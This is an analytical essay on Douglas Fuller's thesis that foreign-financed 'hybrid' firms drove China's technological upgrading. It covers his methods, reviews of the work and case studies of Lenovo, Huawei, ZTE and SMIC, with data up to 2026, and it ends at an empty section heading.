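# Douglas Fuller's "Paper Tigers, Hidden Dragons" and the hybrid-firm thesis of Chinese technology

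## The argument: why the source of a firm's money matters

*Paper Tigers, Hidden Dragons* (2016), a book by the political economist Douglas Fuller, examines why some technology firms in China get better at their technology while others, often with far more money, do not. Fuller begins by asking how China produced a number of vibrant high-technology companies despite a wasteful financial system and state-owned firms that destroyed assets. His answer is that the best of these companies largely bypassed the Chinese financial system. Their managers were ethnic Chinese, their money came from abroad, and they made China the centre of their operations. He calls these firms hybrids, and they are the hidden dragons of the title. The paper tigers are domestic firms that depend on state loans, subsidies and orders.

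Fuller taught at Zhejiang University's School of Management when the book came out, and a Cutter Consortium profile lists him as an associate professor at Copenhagen Business School. He first made the argument a decade earlier in his MIT doctoral dissertation, *Creating Ladders out of Chains* (2005), which explains the causal chain, the tests and the limits in detail.

### How finance shapes technology

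The dissertation's argument starts from a firm's relation to the state, which determines where the firm can borrow. State banks lend generously to a favoured group of firms. Many are state-owned, but Fuller includes any domestic firm with lavish state credit and procurement, whatever its legal form. Private domestic firms outside this group can barely borrow. The state largely kept foreign-registered firms away from domestic banks but let them raise capital abroad.

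Fuller thinks officials opened China to foreign money partly by accident. Beijing created four special economic zones in 1979. Other localities saw the zones' gains and demanded the same privileges, and by the late 1990s wholly foreign-owned subsidiaries had become the norm. Earlier investors had mostly relied on a Chinese joint-venture partner, who might requisition funds or make the venture hire the partner's own workers, which Taiwanese businessmen called "eating the capital".

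The source of a firm's money determines whether its budget constraint is hard or soft. The constraint is hard when nobody else will cover the firm's debts, so the firm fails if it cannot pay. It is soft when the firm can expect a rescue, usually from the state. A technology company under a hard constraint has to keep up technically to survive. Fuller concludes from the evidence that a soft constraint does not work better, even though a firm that cannot go bankrupt is free to gamble on difficult research. Managers of state-owned firms answer to officials who reward size and the appearance of modernity, so they buy machines and neglect the people who must run them. He cites an estimate by Wu Renhong that Chinese state firms spent one dollar on learning to use a technology for every ten they spent on acquiring it, while Japanese and Korean firms spent ten on learning for every one on acquisition.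 Easy credit also makes firms slack, and guaranteed state orders let them profit from skills they already have. Fuller therefore considers it likely that most favoured firms will not upgrade, though some will.

Fuller uses a firm's source of finance to explain why it upgrades its technology, but he needs another variable, operational strategy, to explain why it would do so in China. A firm with a China-based strategy treats its Chinese operation as the core of the business and builds its main technical skills there, while a multinational treats China as one location among many.

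Much of what an engineer knows cannot be written in a manual. Fuller found that most of this knowledge came to China with returnees, ethnic Chinese engineers coming home from places such as Silicon Valley. Few of them joined neglected domestic firms, which had poor prospects and no easy way to pay them in shares. State-favoured firms attracted returnees but made little use of them.

| Firm type | Finance | Incentive and ability to upgrade | Strategy | Predicted contribution to China |
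|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected domestic firm | Little or none | Cannot afford the attempt | China-based | Low |
| State-favoured domestic firm | State banks and procurement; soft constraint | Has money, but weak incentives and declining skills | China-based | Low |
| Multinational | Foreign; harder constraint | Strong | China is one site among many | Low to moderate |
| Hybrid | Foreign; harder constraint | Strong | China-based | High |

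In a hypothetical case, an engineer with ten years in California wants to start a firm in Shanghai to design a mobile-phone chip. The firm will need thirty local graduates and two years of work before its first sale. If it is Chinese-registered and has no political connections, the banks turn it down, and the engineer gives up or ends up copying someone's old design. If the founder has a patron in the city government, the firm gets the loan and an order from a state telecom company. It buys expensive equipment and delivers a passable chip, but it has no pressing reason to design a better one because the next order does not depend on it.

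Suppose instead that the project belongs to an American multinational. The company will close the product line if the chip can't beat its rivals, so it gives the design to its best designers, who are in Texas, and sends the routine layout work to Shanghai. Finally, suppose the engineer registers the company offshore and raises the two years of funding from venture capitalists in California and Hong Kong. Once that money is spent, the company will get no more unless the chip sells. The founder has staked the company on engineers in Shanghai, so they do the hard part of the design and get the training it requires.

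Two testable predictions follow from this argument. Foreign-financed firms, both hybrids and multinationals, should contribute more to China's technological upgrading than domestic firms. Hybrids should also contribute more than multinationals, although both face the same discipline from their investors.

### What Fuller measured, and whom he asked

In his dissertation, Fuller measures a firm's contribution by how many workers and suppliers gain new technical skills and how advanced those skills are. He leaves out profit and market share, so a company could score well and still go bankrupt a few years later. He counts learning as well as invention, so when the most advanced chip factories worked at 90 nanometres (a label for a generation of chipmaking technology, where smaller is newer), a firm that moved from 500 to 180 was still upgrading.

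Fuller then applies several tests. The skill must be scarce in China outside the firm. Teaching an engineer to use chip-design software counts, but teaching a worker to place one component on a circuit board does not, because millions can already do it. Fuller discounts the gain if the firm is meanwhile falling further behind the world frontier. Local staff or suppliers must acquire the knowledge, so that it stays when the expatriates leave. The technology must also have some prospect of selling at a profit, so Fuller excludes any firm that consistently sells more than half its output to the Chinese state.

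Under the rule about state sales, a firm that depends on government orders cannot score, however skilled its engineers are, so part of the case against state-favoured firms is true by definition. Fuller defends the threshold as lenient because few information-technology firms of any size anywhere sell half their output to their own government. He concedes that telecom equipment, one of his own cases, is the major exception.

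Fuller's evidence comes mainly from semi-structured interviews, 323 for the dissertation, including 214 from 2001 and 2002, and about 500 for the book. Because technology companies boast and some had reverse engineering to hide, he checked what each firm told him against the accounts of people who did business with it. Suppliers knew what their customers could not do for themselves, chip designers knew which factories were reliable, and venture capitalists had sent technical staff to inspect companies they might invest in. For instance, most of the major Taiwanese suppliers of computer and telecom hardware consistently told him that their Chinese customers, except Huawei, lacked technical skill.

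Interviews are a good way to find out whether a laboratory is real, but the informants were not evenly spread. Of the 323 interviews, 152 were with foreign businesses and 80 with domestic ones, and a Taiwanese supplier or an American investor may have had reasons to think poorly of Chinese competitors. Interviews also cannot settle cause and effect. If venture capitalists chose to fund the ablest founders, hybrids might have done well regardless of where their money came from.

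Fuller partly answers this. A consultant to the American company Lucent tried to teach chip-design and management skills at Huajing, a state chip firm, with little success. He then successfully trained engineers at two foreign-financed firms, one of them his own start-up. A few foreign-financed firms also found state patrons and, in Fuller's phrase, went "from upgrading champs to procurement chumps". These cases are few, but in each one the person or the company stays the same while the source of money changes, so they are stronger evidence than a comparison of averages.

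Surveys from 1992, 1995 and 1998 count against the explanation that foreign-financed firms simply hired more returnees. Slightly more returnees went to domestic enterprises than to foreign ones, yet the domestic enterprises did little upgrading. Fuller also argues that tax breaks don't explain foreign firms' edge, because domestic firms paid the lower effective rate. Many hybrids were new companies that owned no technology, so he also rejects the explanation that foreign firms merely started with more of it.

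*Building Ladders out of Chains* (Fuller 2013, *Journal of Development Studies*) added patent data, in which hybrids outperformed other firms. Patent counts are an unreliable measure in China, for reasons the book documents. As Andrew Tylecote (2017) recounts in his *China Journal* review of the book, a national plan called for filings to rise from 1.2 million in 2010 to 2 million by 2015. China reached that target in 2012, after local governments had set 150 targets of their own and Beijing had made patent applications one of the criteria for judging state-firm managers. But this pressure to file should have inflated the counts of state-owned firms at least as much as those of hybrids, so it is unlikely to explain the hybrids' lead.

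### Where the argument should hold

Hybrids are mostly small, and Fuller does not expect them to succeed everywhere. In the dissertation he says the industry must be modular and have a fast clockspeed. In a modular industry, specialised firms can each perform one narrow step and pass the result on in digital form. A chip designer can then hire a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs, instead of building a factory. The designer must trust the foundry with its secrets, so the arrangement also requires protection of intellectual property. Clockspeed, a measure Fuller takes from the management scholar Charles Fine, is how quickly one generation of products replaces another. An established company's size protects it less when generations are short.

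Newcomers need both divided production and fast product turnover. Before digital design files, computing moved quickly, but large integrated companies still dominated it. Commercial aircraft go ten to twenty years between generations, and Fuller sees little opening for newcomers there or in shipbuilding, petrochemicals or machine tools. He thought cars and bicycles were opening up and that photonics might follow. The 2013 patent results fit this pattern because the hybrids' lead was greatest in technology-intensive sectors with divided production and fast turnover.

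The conditions on countries are looser. A country needs skilled emigrants, or at least enough engineers to produce some, and a financial system bad enough to be worth avoiding. Fuller names India and Russia as candidates and mentions Armenia, Poland and Mexico. Countries with very little education cannot use the model, and countries that can invest their own savings well do not need it. Fuller considers post-war Japan and Taiwan better models because they kept nearly all the returns at home, whereas a hybrid economy pays foreign investors and depends on them to keep investing.

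### Between the free market and the developmental state

Economists and political scientists had long argued over how poor countries catch up. The free-market side, which Fuller identifies with the Washington Consensus of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, wanted open trade and small government, and warned that subsidies produce firms that are good mainly at getting subsidies. Scholars of the developmental state, among them Chalmers Johnson, Alice Amsden and Robert Wade, answered that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had grown rich by directing credit. An open market may leave a country making clothes efficiently when a costly move into steel would have earned it more in the long run.

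Fuller draws on both views. He accepts that markets alone will not enable a poor country to master difficult technology, and that foreign investors have little reason to care whether it does. But developmental states could withdraw credit from firms that performed badly, and in his reading China's state could not. Officials who controlled lending bore none of the losses, and local governments undercut the ministries' plans. In hybrid firms, foreign investors provide the discipline that Chinese banks lack, and the managers' attachment to China replaces the pressure that states elsewhere put on foreign firms. Fuller describes this as importing market institutions, because foreign lenders' rules and habits come with their loans even though the lenders stay abroad.

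Other scholars, notably AnnaLee Saxenian, had already credited networks of returning engineers with much of Asia's technical progress. Fuller objects that they expected these networks to work in much the same way whichever firm the engineers joined.

### Reviews and objections

Reviewers liked the book. Tylecote, of the University of Sheffield, found its account of government failure persuasive and called it required reading for anyone serious about Chinese high technology. The host of a Council on Foreign Relations podcast thought it "possibly the best China book I have read all year". Phillip Orchard, in Geopolitical Futures' *What We're Reading*, concluded from it that China's technological successes would be spotty at best. Orchard also cites Huawei as a successful hybrid, but this is a misreading. The dissertation places Huawei among the Chinese firms rather than the hybrids, and the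 error matters because a Chinese firm's success fits the theory poorly.

The theory is most open to attack in how it defines the China-based strategy. In the dissertation, a firm counted as China-based if it met two of three tests: it described its strategy that way, its senior managers worked in China, or its managers or owners were ethnic Chinese. Ethnicity is therefore both part of the definition and the supposed cause, which can make the argument seem circular. Fuller responds that he judged non-Chinese firms without the ethnic test and found none that qualified, which is a fairly good answer.

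It is less clear why ethnicity should matter. Fuller suggests that ethnic Chinese managers understood the country better, felt some loyalty to it, or believed in advantages that may not have existed, and he says his argument does not depend on which explanation is right. Yet TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, was as ethnically Chinese as any hybrid, and he describes it as hostile to China. A theory of the strategy would have to explain which ethnic Chinese managers adopt it and which do not.

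The theory may also seem to give the Chinese state too little credit, partly because Fuller defines industrial policy narrowly, as steering resources into chosen sectors. He denies that China succeeded at this, but he grants that local governments courted foreign investors and venture funds, and that industrial zones gave low taxes to both foreign and domestic firms. He even counts these efforts as part of the reason that skills stay in China when a company leaves.

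Fuller's dissertation compares types of firm and barely covers variation within a type, so it does less to explain why some hybrids thrived and others did not. It does imply that a hybrid will stop improving once it depends on state orders, and that one in a slow or poorly divided industry will struggle. It also gives little weight to politics across the Taiwan Strait. Taipei barred its chip-design houses from investing in China, but they did so anyway, most of them under different Chinese names. Fuller notes that the ban makes firms harder to classify, but does not use it to explain which ones succeeded.

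Tylecote suggests a simpler explanation: a hybrid also has to make serious money. By his account, most of the chip hybrids didn't, and they either failed or came under state control, while the internet hybrids Alibaba and Tencent prospered with protection from foreign competition. If he is right, the most successful hidden dragons owed a good deal to the Chinese state after all.

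## Computers and telecom equipment: Lenovo, ZTE and Huawei

In his dissertation, Fuller tests the argument on computers and telecom equipment, which made up nearly 60 per cent of China's information-technology output in 2002. He classes Lenovo, ZTE and Huawei as state-favoured domestic firms. The multinationals include IBM, Motorola and Microsoft. The hybrids include Hon Hai (Foxconn) and Inventec, Taiwanese manufacturers whose heads announced in the late 1990s that they would build their companies around China.

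Fuller adapts a scale from Alice Amsden and Ted Tschang to compare what engineers did in these firms. The scale runs from basic research at the top, through the creation of new products and detailed design, to the last adjustments before manufacture or, in software, the writing and testing of code.

### Lenovo and its suppliers

Much of Fuller's evidence on Chinese computer brands comes from the Taiwanese companies that built their machines. He interviewed the ten largest Taiwanese notebook makers. Several had supplied Lenovo, Founder and Ziguang, the three leading Chinese notebook brands, and told him that these customers took designs off the shelf and could not even write specifications as Dell did. A former manager whom a state electronics company had seconded to one of the three brands gave the same assessment, which suggests that the suppliers were not just being condescending towards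 mainlanders.

Lenovo had once been more capable. An institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded it as Legend, with a loan of 200,000 yuan, and its engineer Ni Guangnan developed a card that let personal computers handle Chinese characters. The company then became the world's fifth-largest supplier of motherboards, the main circuit boards of computers, and sold 70 per cent of them abroad. In 1992 the electronics ministry brought it into the national production plan. State buyers' share of its sales rose from 14 per cent in 1994 to 31 per cent in 1996. Ni wanted to keep investing in software and move into chips, but chief executive Liu Chuanzhi disagreed, and the company ousted Ni in 1995. By 2001 Lenovo was looking outside the company for motherboard technology, and in 2003 it sold half of its motherboard business.

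On Fuller's account, reliable state support let Liu put off developing technology, and the company later found it had lost the ability to do so. A failed venture with Toshiba left it with a notebook production line it did not know how to run. When Fuller visited a laboratory where Lenovo and the Taiwanese company Gigabyte were supposedly developing motherboards together, he found only Gigabyte's staff.

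The timing of Lenovo's decline fits Fuller's theory, but other causes could also explain it. Microsoft had released good Chinese-language software, and Taiwanese rivals were improving their motherboards. Either would have hurt Lenovo regardless of who financed it.

Fuller also gave Lenovo no credit for agreeing to buy IBM's personal-computer division in 2004, because the 1,900 research staff who came with it worked in North Carolina. He doubted that Lenovo could keep IBM's customers, but Lenovo went on to become the world's largest maker of personal computers. His commercial forecast was wrong, though his verdict on Lenovo's skills in China may still be right, because he does not measure market share.

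### What the foreign-financed firms did

Multinationals trained the most engineers, but hybrids gave theirs harder work. Fuller counted about 15,000 research staff at the multinationals he could check and about 5,000 at eight hybrids. Of these multinationals, only Microsoft created new products in China, where it was designing hardware for its Xbox console. The others mostly wrote code, adapted products to the local market or did detailed design. IBM had a laboratory for basic science, but people close to it told Fuller that it avoided anything near IBM's products so that departing staff could not take commercial secrets. All eight hybrids created new products in China, and three did basic research. Even on a generous count, domestic firms had only 3,400 engineers doing comparable work, 3,000 of them at Huawei, and none of the firms did anything more advanced than detailed design.

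The ranking by American patents was similar. By January 2005 hybrids held 503 for work done in China, multinationals held 103 and domestic firms held 45, only seven of them in information technology. But Hon Hai alone held 355 of the hybrids' patents, and a single Taiwanese conglomerate employed 3,000 of their engineers. These were established companies that raised money much as multinationals did, so the results are better evidence of the effect of a China-based strategy than of the effect of foreign finance on new firms.

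A case from the mobile-phone industry shows more directly how strategy matters. One of the world's largest phone makers had let the ethnic Chinese director of its Beijing centre begin designing whole phones there. When the company cut its new models from at least 20 a year to no more than five, it moved the design work back to its home country. The director found a Taiwanese investor, left with part of the team and started a company near Shanghai that designed advanced phones for China and abroad.

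The same phone maker had also trained engineers at a joint venture with a state-owned company. Their managers, who came from the state-owned partner, attempted so many models that none reached the market before it was out of date. The American subsidiary of a Taiwanese company then hired the best engineers and put them to work on handsets and components.

### Why state support produced weak champions

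The Chinese government tried to build national telecom champions through research programmes, orders from state-owned phone companies, and joint ventures in which foreign partners had to hand over technology. This seemed to work at first, and by 1997 local production supplied 80 per cent of the Chinese market for some products, including the main switches for fixed-line telephones. But by 2003 most of the leading companies had declined or come under foreign ownership, as Fuller's revenue figures show.

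| Company | Revenue in 1997 (billion yuan) | Revenue in 2003 (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Julong | 5.0 | Negligible |
| Shanghai Bell | 4.6 | Under Alcatel's control from 2001 |
| Huawei | 4.2 | 31.7 |
| ZTE | 2.0 | 17.0 |
| BISC | 2.0 | Negligible; Siemens bought it |
| Datang | 0.5 | 2.1 (2002 figure) |

Shanghai Bell sold essentially the same switch for twenty years. Officials gave Datang the central role in a Chinese standard for mobile networks, but its engineers were not capable enough for the role, and Huawei displaced it in one of the main development programmes. In his review of Fuller, Tylecote traces such failures to officials who controlled subsidies and purchasing without the industrial expertise to judge what they were buying. He adds that lower-level officials often knew what they were doing and were helping friends and relations.

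The support also came with little monitoring. An executive at one of the three notebook brands told Fuller that he did not fear foreign competition after China joined the World Trade Organization, because officials had privately agreed to keep buying local brands. Other companies had to serve political ends. Tsinghua University put party officials in charge of its businesses. One of those businesses, Tongfang, opened a chemical company in poor Jiangxi province because the government had told the university to help the region.

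Patent targets show how the system could fail even when everyone did as Beijing asked. Officials who cannot judge technology need something to count, and the national plan had them count patent filings. Besides the local targets and the pressure on state-firm managers, the state had paid small and medium-sized firms more than 10 billion yuan since 1999 to encourage and reward patenting. The easiest response was to file more patents, whatever the quality of the inventions, and the patent office had good reason to be lenient. China met its 2015 target three years early, but the office's head of research had conceded in 2011 that quality remained a concern.

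The incentives were difficult to change because growth also depended on them. Premier Li Keqiang repeatedly promised to rely less on hard economic targets when judging local officials, then returned to them whenever the economy slowed.

### Huawei against ZTE

Huawei and ZTE grew under the same protection as the companies that collapsed. Fuller disputes some observers' view that Huawei succeeded because of its political connections. Shanghai Bell and Datang were just as well connected, he argues, and Huawei's competitors told him that officials did not favour it over other Chinese suppliers. All these companies could also sit on the boards that tested foreign equipment before approving it for sale. Huawei and ZTE used this access to take the equipment apart and learn to copy it, while the others made little use of it. Fuller's reply is convincing, but it weakens his own explanation, because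 companies with similar state support had very different results.

In 2005 Fuller played down what ZTE and Huawei had achieved, calling them fast followers that did detailed design at best. The state still bought 85 to 88 per cent of ZTE's output and 60 per cent of Huawei's, and he suspected that easy credit let them sell abroad below cost.

He later took a much more favourable view of Huawei. In the ChinaTalk podcast interview *How China Can Take Over Tech*, he says of its founder, Ren Zhengfei, that "there was a method to his madness". Ren could have relied on state orders, but he took the high risk of seeking foreign contracts early so that Huawei would improve by competing with the best. ZTE relied more on the home market and, when it went abroad, used subsidised loans from the state-owned China Development Bank to sell in African countries where prices were too low to interest the leading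 foreign firms. The notes to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Paper Tigers and Hidden Dragons of China’s Tech Sector* call firms like Huawei "irrational" and count them among the hidden dragons alongside the hybrids.

"Irrational" here means that Ren ignored the incentives in front of him. Such an exception is compatible with Fuller's theory, since he claimed only that most favoured firms would fail to upgrade. But the label does not help predict which firms will be the exceptions, because nobody can identify a productively irrational founder until the company has succeeded.

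Fuller's account of what Ren did is more useful than the label. Foreign customers had no reason to rescue a Chinese supplier, so selling to them imposed some of the discipline on Huawei that Chinese banks did not. If that is why Huawei improved, firms can get discipline from exporting as well as from foreign finance. Amsden had already made a similar argument about South Korea, where the state tied its support for companies to their exports. Fuller can still argue that discipline matters, but he has to give up much of his claim that the source of a firm's money decides the outcome.

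Huawei also differs less from ZTE than Fuller suggests. The *Wall Street Journal* estimated in 2019 that Huawei had received up to $75 billion in state support, much of it credit from state lenders, including the China Development Bank. In its earlier years, Huawei formed joint ventures that shared profits with state-owned enterprises and officials. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, said that without government protection the company would easily have been destroyed.

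### The case for the state

Li and Lazonick (2022), in *China's Development Path*, describe the state's role in the same history more favorably. They argue that innovation needs managers who control investment and understand the technology, employees who learn together over many years, and funding that keeps them together until a product sells. The state contributed by educating engineers, building infrastructure and funding research, and then leaving managers alone. Legend's managers controlled their own budget and hiring, and nobody in government had promised to bail the company out.

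In their account, Huawei was built mainly on its own profits. Ren's five co-founders left after he took the risk of developing switches in-house. From 1990 he sold shares to employees at one yuan each, which kept the company off the stock market and let it reinvest what it earned. Huawei and ZTE both launched digital switches in 1993, following a design by Julong, whose engineers had worked on military computers. Both spent around a tenth of their revenue on research and recruited engineers trained by joint ventures. They sold first to rural areas, where the big foreign suppliers were weaker, and Huawei sent many engineers to remote sites to fix faults.

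The two accounts disagree most over state procurement. Fuller treats it as weakening the discipline on companies. Li and Lazonick point out that until 1998 local phone operators chose their own equipment, so a supplier had many state customers to win over. Fuller also notes that operators switched to cheaper Chinese suppliers, but he gives this little weight. If Li and Lazonick are right, state orders can discipline a company as long as suppliers have to compete for them.

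ZTE's record supports Fuller's critics. By 2020 it had 10 per cent of the world market for communications infrastructure, against 31 per cent for Huawei and 15 per cent each for Ericsson and Nokia. ZTE was partly state-owned and took the course that Fuller thought would weaken a company, yet it outlasted Nortel and Lucent. Calling Huawei irrational does not explain ZTE's survival.

Li and Lazonick are less convincing about failure. Julong had the public research, the first successful Chinese switch and more revenue than Huawei in 1997, but it still collapsed. Committed money and capable managers are easy to recognise once a company has succeeded. They record that Lenovo remained China's largest computer maker but do not discuss the loss of its motherboard skills. The American think tank ITIF makes a different objection in *How China’s Mercantilist Policies Have Undermined Global Innovation*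 (2020), arguing that the policies behind Huawei and ZTE harmed innovation elsewhere. Neither Fuller nor Li and Lazonick weigh such losses against China's gains.

### Huawei and ZTE up to 2026

Huawei's chip-design arm, HiSilicon, shows how far its engineers had moved beyond the work Fuller described in 2005. By 2019 HiSilicon accounted for 15 per cent of the revenue of the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, second only to Apple, and in 2020 TSMC was making its phone processors at 5 nanometres, then the most advanced process available. Like the hybrids, HiSilicon relied on a modular industry, designing chips in China and paying a foreign foundry to make them. This left it exposed when the American government made TSMC stop supplying Huawei in 2020, and by the second quarter of 2021 Huawei was no longer among the five best-selling phone brands in China. It recovered after a Chinese foundry began making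 its phone processors in 2023. China's smartphone shipments fell by 15.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, but Huawei's grew, according to TechNode's *Huawei grows as China’s smartphone shipments fall 15.4% in third quarter* (2026).

Research takes a growing share of Huawei's revenue. Huawei (2026) reported revenue of 880.9 billion yuan for 2025, a net profit of 68 billion and research spending of 192.3 billion, or 21.8 per cent of revenue. In the first half of 2026, research spending rose by a quarter to 121.4 billion yuan, about 26 per cent of revenue, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei’s First-Half Profit Falls 36% Amid Record R&D Spending* (2026). The higher research spending and rising component costs both contributed to a 36 per cent fall in profit.

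Huawei was plainly in favour with Beijing by February 2025, when Xi Jinping met the heads of China's technology companies and Ren had the most prominent seat, as Phenomenal World's *Huawei the Hydra* (2025) recounts. On Fuller's theory, a company in this position should be growing slack, but Huawei is doing the opposite. The American restrictions may explain why. They cut Huawei off from TSMC's chips, so it had to develop replacements with its Chinese suppliers however much support it had at home. Huawei may also be able to let profits fall because it expects the state to back it. Which explanation matters more cannot be determined from its accounts alone.

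ZTE is now much smaller than Huawei. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 116.8 billion yuan, less than Huawei spent on research in six months. China's three state-owned phone operators planned to invest about 260 billion yuan in 2026, down from 353 billion in 2023, and ZTE has turned to servers and data centres to make up for the decline. Wang Jing (2026), in *National Business Daily*, reports that computing products now bring in 38 per cent of ZTE's revenue. Total revenue rose by 16 per cent, but profit fell by 24 per cent. ZTE is therefore still vulnerable when state customers cut back, as Fuller would expect, although its international revenue grew by more than 30 per cent.

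### What the statistics on subsidies show

Studies of many firms avoid generalising from a few famous companies. *Picking Winners?*, by Lee Branstetter, Guangwei Li and Mengjia Ren (2022), uses the annual reports of companies listed on China's stock exchanges from 2007 to 2018. Subsidies tended to go to less productive companies, and recipients had slower productivity growth afterwards. Even subsidies meant for research did not raise productivity. These findings are consistent with Fuller's low opinion of official judgement, but the study covers direct subsidies, not the cheap loans and state orders that matter most in his account. Comparing listed companies also provides little evidence about hybrids, many of which registered offshore.

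The evidence is more favourable to state support where companies had to compete. In *Industrial Policy and Competition*, Philippe Aghion, Jing Cai, Mathias Dewatripont and colleagues (2015) studied subsidies, tax holidays, cheap loans and tariffs for medium-sized and large Chinese industrial enterprises from 1998 to 2007. They measured competition by how far prices in a sector exceeded costs. State support raised productivity growth when it went to competitive sectors or when officials spread it across many firms in a sector. This could help explain why Huawei and ZTE improved while selling to the state. The finding supports Fuller's emphasis on discipline, but suggests that domestic competition can provide that discipline without foreign investors.

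Di Guo, Yan Guo and Kun Jiang (2016), in *Government-subsidized R&D and firm innovation*, examined Innofund, a state programme for small and medium-sized technology firms. Using data on manufacturers from 1998 to 2007, they compared recipients with similar firms that got no grant, and with the recipients' own results before the grant. Recipients produced more patents, earned more from new products and exported more. The patent result deserves some caution because firms were under pressure to file patents, but the sales and export results are harder to dismiss. The recipients resemble Fuller's neglected domestic firms more than his state-favoured ones, and he too held that lack of money kept neglected firms from upgrading.

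All three studies examine how state support affects the firms that receive it. None of them measures whether a firm's financiers would let it fail, which Fuller's mechanism depends on.

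## Chip factories: SMIC, its rivals and the state-funded memory makers

Chip factories, or fabs, are a hard test of Fuller's argument because they need far more money than most foreign-financed start-ups can raise. *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy Past and Present* (2019) puts the cost of an advanced fab at $10 billion or more. The machines also lose value quickly. At SMIC, China's largest foundry, depreciation and amortisation made up about 42 per cent of the cost of sales in the third quarter of 2026, according to a calculation in iFeng's *SMIC Beats Third-Quarter Guidance* (2026). A fab therefore has to run close to full capacity for years to earn back its cost.

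Chip manufacturing is also less modular than chip design. A foundry leaves the design to its customers, but it can't separate the process for making a chip from the daily running of the plant, and engineers learn much of that process on the job. Rho, Lee and Kim (2015), in *Limited Catch-up in China's Semiconductor Industry*, point out that latecomers struggle to catch up because this knowledge builds up over time while new generations of technology arrive quickly.

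### The state's foundries and SMIC

Fuller's dissertation begins its history of Chinese chipmaking with two expensive state projects. The government launched the 908 Project in 1990 to build a modern fab for Huajing, the state chip firm in Wuxi. The project cost 2 billion yuan and took eight years. When engineering professors from MIT visited in January 1998, the fab was almost empty because Huajing's staff did not know what products to make in it.

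CSMC, a Hong Kong company with links to a Taiwanese chipmaker, rented the fab later that year and took a majority stake in 1999. It kept Huajing's engineers and filled the plant with orders for simple chips. Because the building and most of the staff stayed the same, the case is some of Fuller's best evidence that ownership mattered. But CSMC also brought a workable business plan and a few experienced Taiwanese managers, which may have mattered as much as where its money came from.

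The 909 Project cost five times as much. The central government and Shanghai created a company called Huahong, which built a fab with the Japanese chipmaker NEC. NEC trained each Chinese engineer in a narrow task and kept to itself the knowledge of how the whole process fitted together. China's science ministry concluded in an internal report that the project had achieved none of its aims. The ministry complained that former officials were running the project, and its main remedy was more government orders.

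Richard Chang, who had spent many years at Texas Instruments and sold an earlier foundry to TSMC, founded SMIC in April 2000. Three foreign investors, Goldman Sachs, Walden and H&Q Asia Pacific, together held 52 per cent of the company before it went public. It was making 130-nanometre chips by 2002. Fuller estimates that the best technology Chinese engineers could run themselves was 19 years behind the world frontier in 1995 and ten years behind in 1998. SMIC reduced the gap to one year.

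| Foundry | Founders and finance | Process node | Distance behind the frontier | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huajing | State; 908 Project | 800–1,200 nm (1998) | About 10 years | Almost none until CSMC took over |
| Huahong NEC | State 71 per cent, NEC 29 per cent | 350 nm (2003) | About 9 years | A potential customer found that the Chinese engineers could not run the process without Japan |
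| ASMC | Philips and Chinese partners; Chinese majority from 2000 | 800–1,000 nm (1998) | 10–12 years | Philips took 85 per cent of output in 1995 |
| Shanghai Belling | State joint venture with Alcatel | 1,200 nm (2003) | More than 15 years | Shanghai Bell placed 85 per cent of orders in 1995 |
| Grace | Winston Wang, of a rich Taiwanese family; undisclosed investors and state loans | 180 nm (2003) | Several years | Sanyo and the American designer SST |
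| SMIC | Richard Chang; mainly foreign investors | 130 nm (2002) | 1 year | Broadcom, Texas Instruments, Samsung and Fujitsu |

SMIC's customer list is strong evidence because these companies had other choices. Executives at SMIC and Grace told Fuller that they would fail if they could not protect their customers' designs. SMIC even won orders from Broadcom, which had been a loyal TSMC customer. TSMC accused SMIC of stealing its secrets, and SMIC paid to settle the case in 2005, so some of SMIC's rapid progress may have come from TSMC.

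Comparing SMIC with Grace helps to separate the effects of foreign finance from those of political connections. President Jiang Zemin's son was involved in Grace, and by 2003 it owed state banks $830 million, against SMIC's $480 million. Grace still fell behind SMIC. Fuller's explanation is that SMIC's managers had more foundry experience and could therefore attract more foreign investment. So SMIC's success may have depended as much on the quality of its team as on the discipline its investors imposed.

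For comparison, the multinational Motorola built a fab in Tianjin, partly to please the officials who regulated its phone business. Many of the engineers it trained in America left for other companies before they could work there. The fab was still producing very little when Motorola sold it to SMIC in 2003. SMIC then began tripling the plant's capacity.

SMIC also had better timing than the state projects. In the late 1990s, American export controls made it doubtful that China could buy the machines for a modern fab, which was one reason officials chose NEC over IBM for the 909 Project. Washington had begun to relax the controls by the time SMIC was buying equipment.

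### How SMIC became a state-backed firm

SMIC began borrowing from state banks early on, but Fuller classed it as a hybrid because foreign investors controlled it and supplied most of its money. When it listed in New York and Hong Kong in March 2004, a company owned by the Shanghai government held 10 per cent and a Beijing University company held 4.8 per cent. Fuller put the state's total share at less than 17 per cent. Only two of the eight directors had definite links to the Chinese state.

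State investors then bought into SMIC. Datang, which Fuller had counted among the weak state champions in telecom equipment, bought 16.6 per cent in 2008 and became the largest shareholder. Chang left the following year after SMIC lost another case against TSMC. The Big Fund, the national chip fund that Beijing set up in 2014, bought more than 11 per cent in 2015. By 2020 SMIC's main shareholders were state-owned. That year the Big Fund and a Shanghai government fund agreed to put $2.25 billion into SMIC's most advanced factory, which reduced SMIC's stake in it to 38.5 per cent.

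SMIC therefore stopped being a hybrid gradually. The earliest reasonable date is 2008, when a state company became its largest shareholder, but 2015 is more convincing because state funds were by then also paying for its expansion. Even in the earlier years, state support as well as foreign finance contributed to its success. The Hoover Institution's *China's Lagging Techno-Nationalism* (2023) names SMIC among the main beneficiaries of a period of state incentives and protection.

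On Fuller's theory, SMIC should have fallen further behind as the state took over. It did, but much of the gap had opened earlier. By the end of the 2000s SMIC was already about three years behind TSMC. It began making 28-nanometre chips in 2015 and 14-nanometre chips in 2019, each about four years after TSMC's equivalent. Its 7-nanometre chip appeared in a Huawei phone in 2023, five years after TSMC began making 7-nanometre chips. SMIC did not regain its 2002 position under state ownership, but the gap grew only slowly.

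SMIC was much further behind in volume, measured in wafers, the silicon discs on which a fab makes many chips at once. Fuller (2021), in *China's Counter-Strategy to American Export Controls in Integrated Circuits*, notes that SMIC could not yet process 15,000 wafers a month at 14 nanometres. TSMC had capacity for 120,000 a month at 7 nanometres and 50,000 at 5.

SMIC's later progress is therefore weak evidence for or against Fuller's thesis. The state paid for its advanced factory, but the company already had the engineers and working habits it had acquired as a hybrid. The memory makers YMTC and CXMT are a better test because the state backed them from the start.

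### The 2019 forecast

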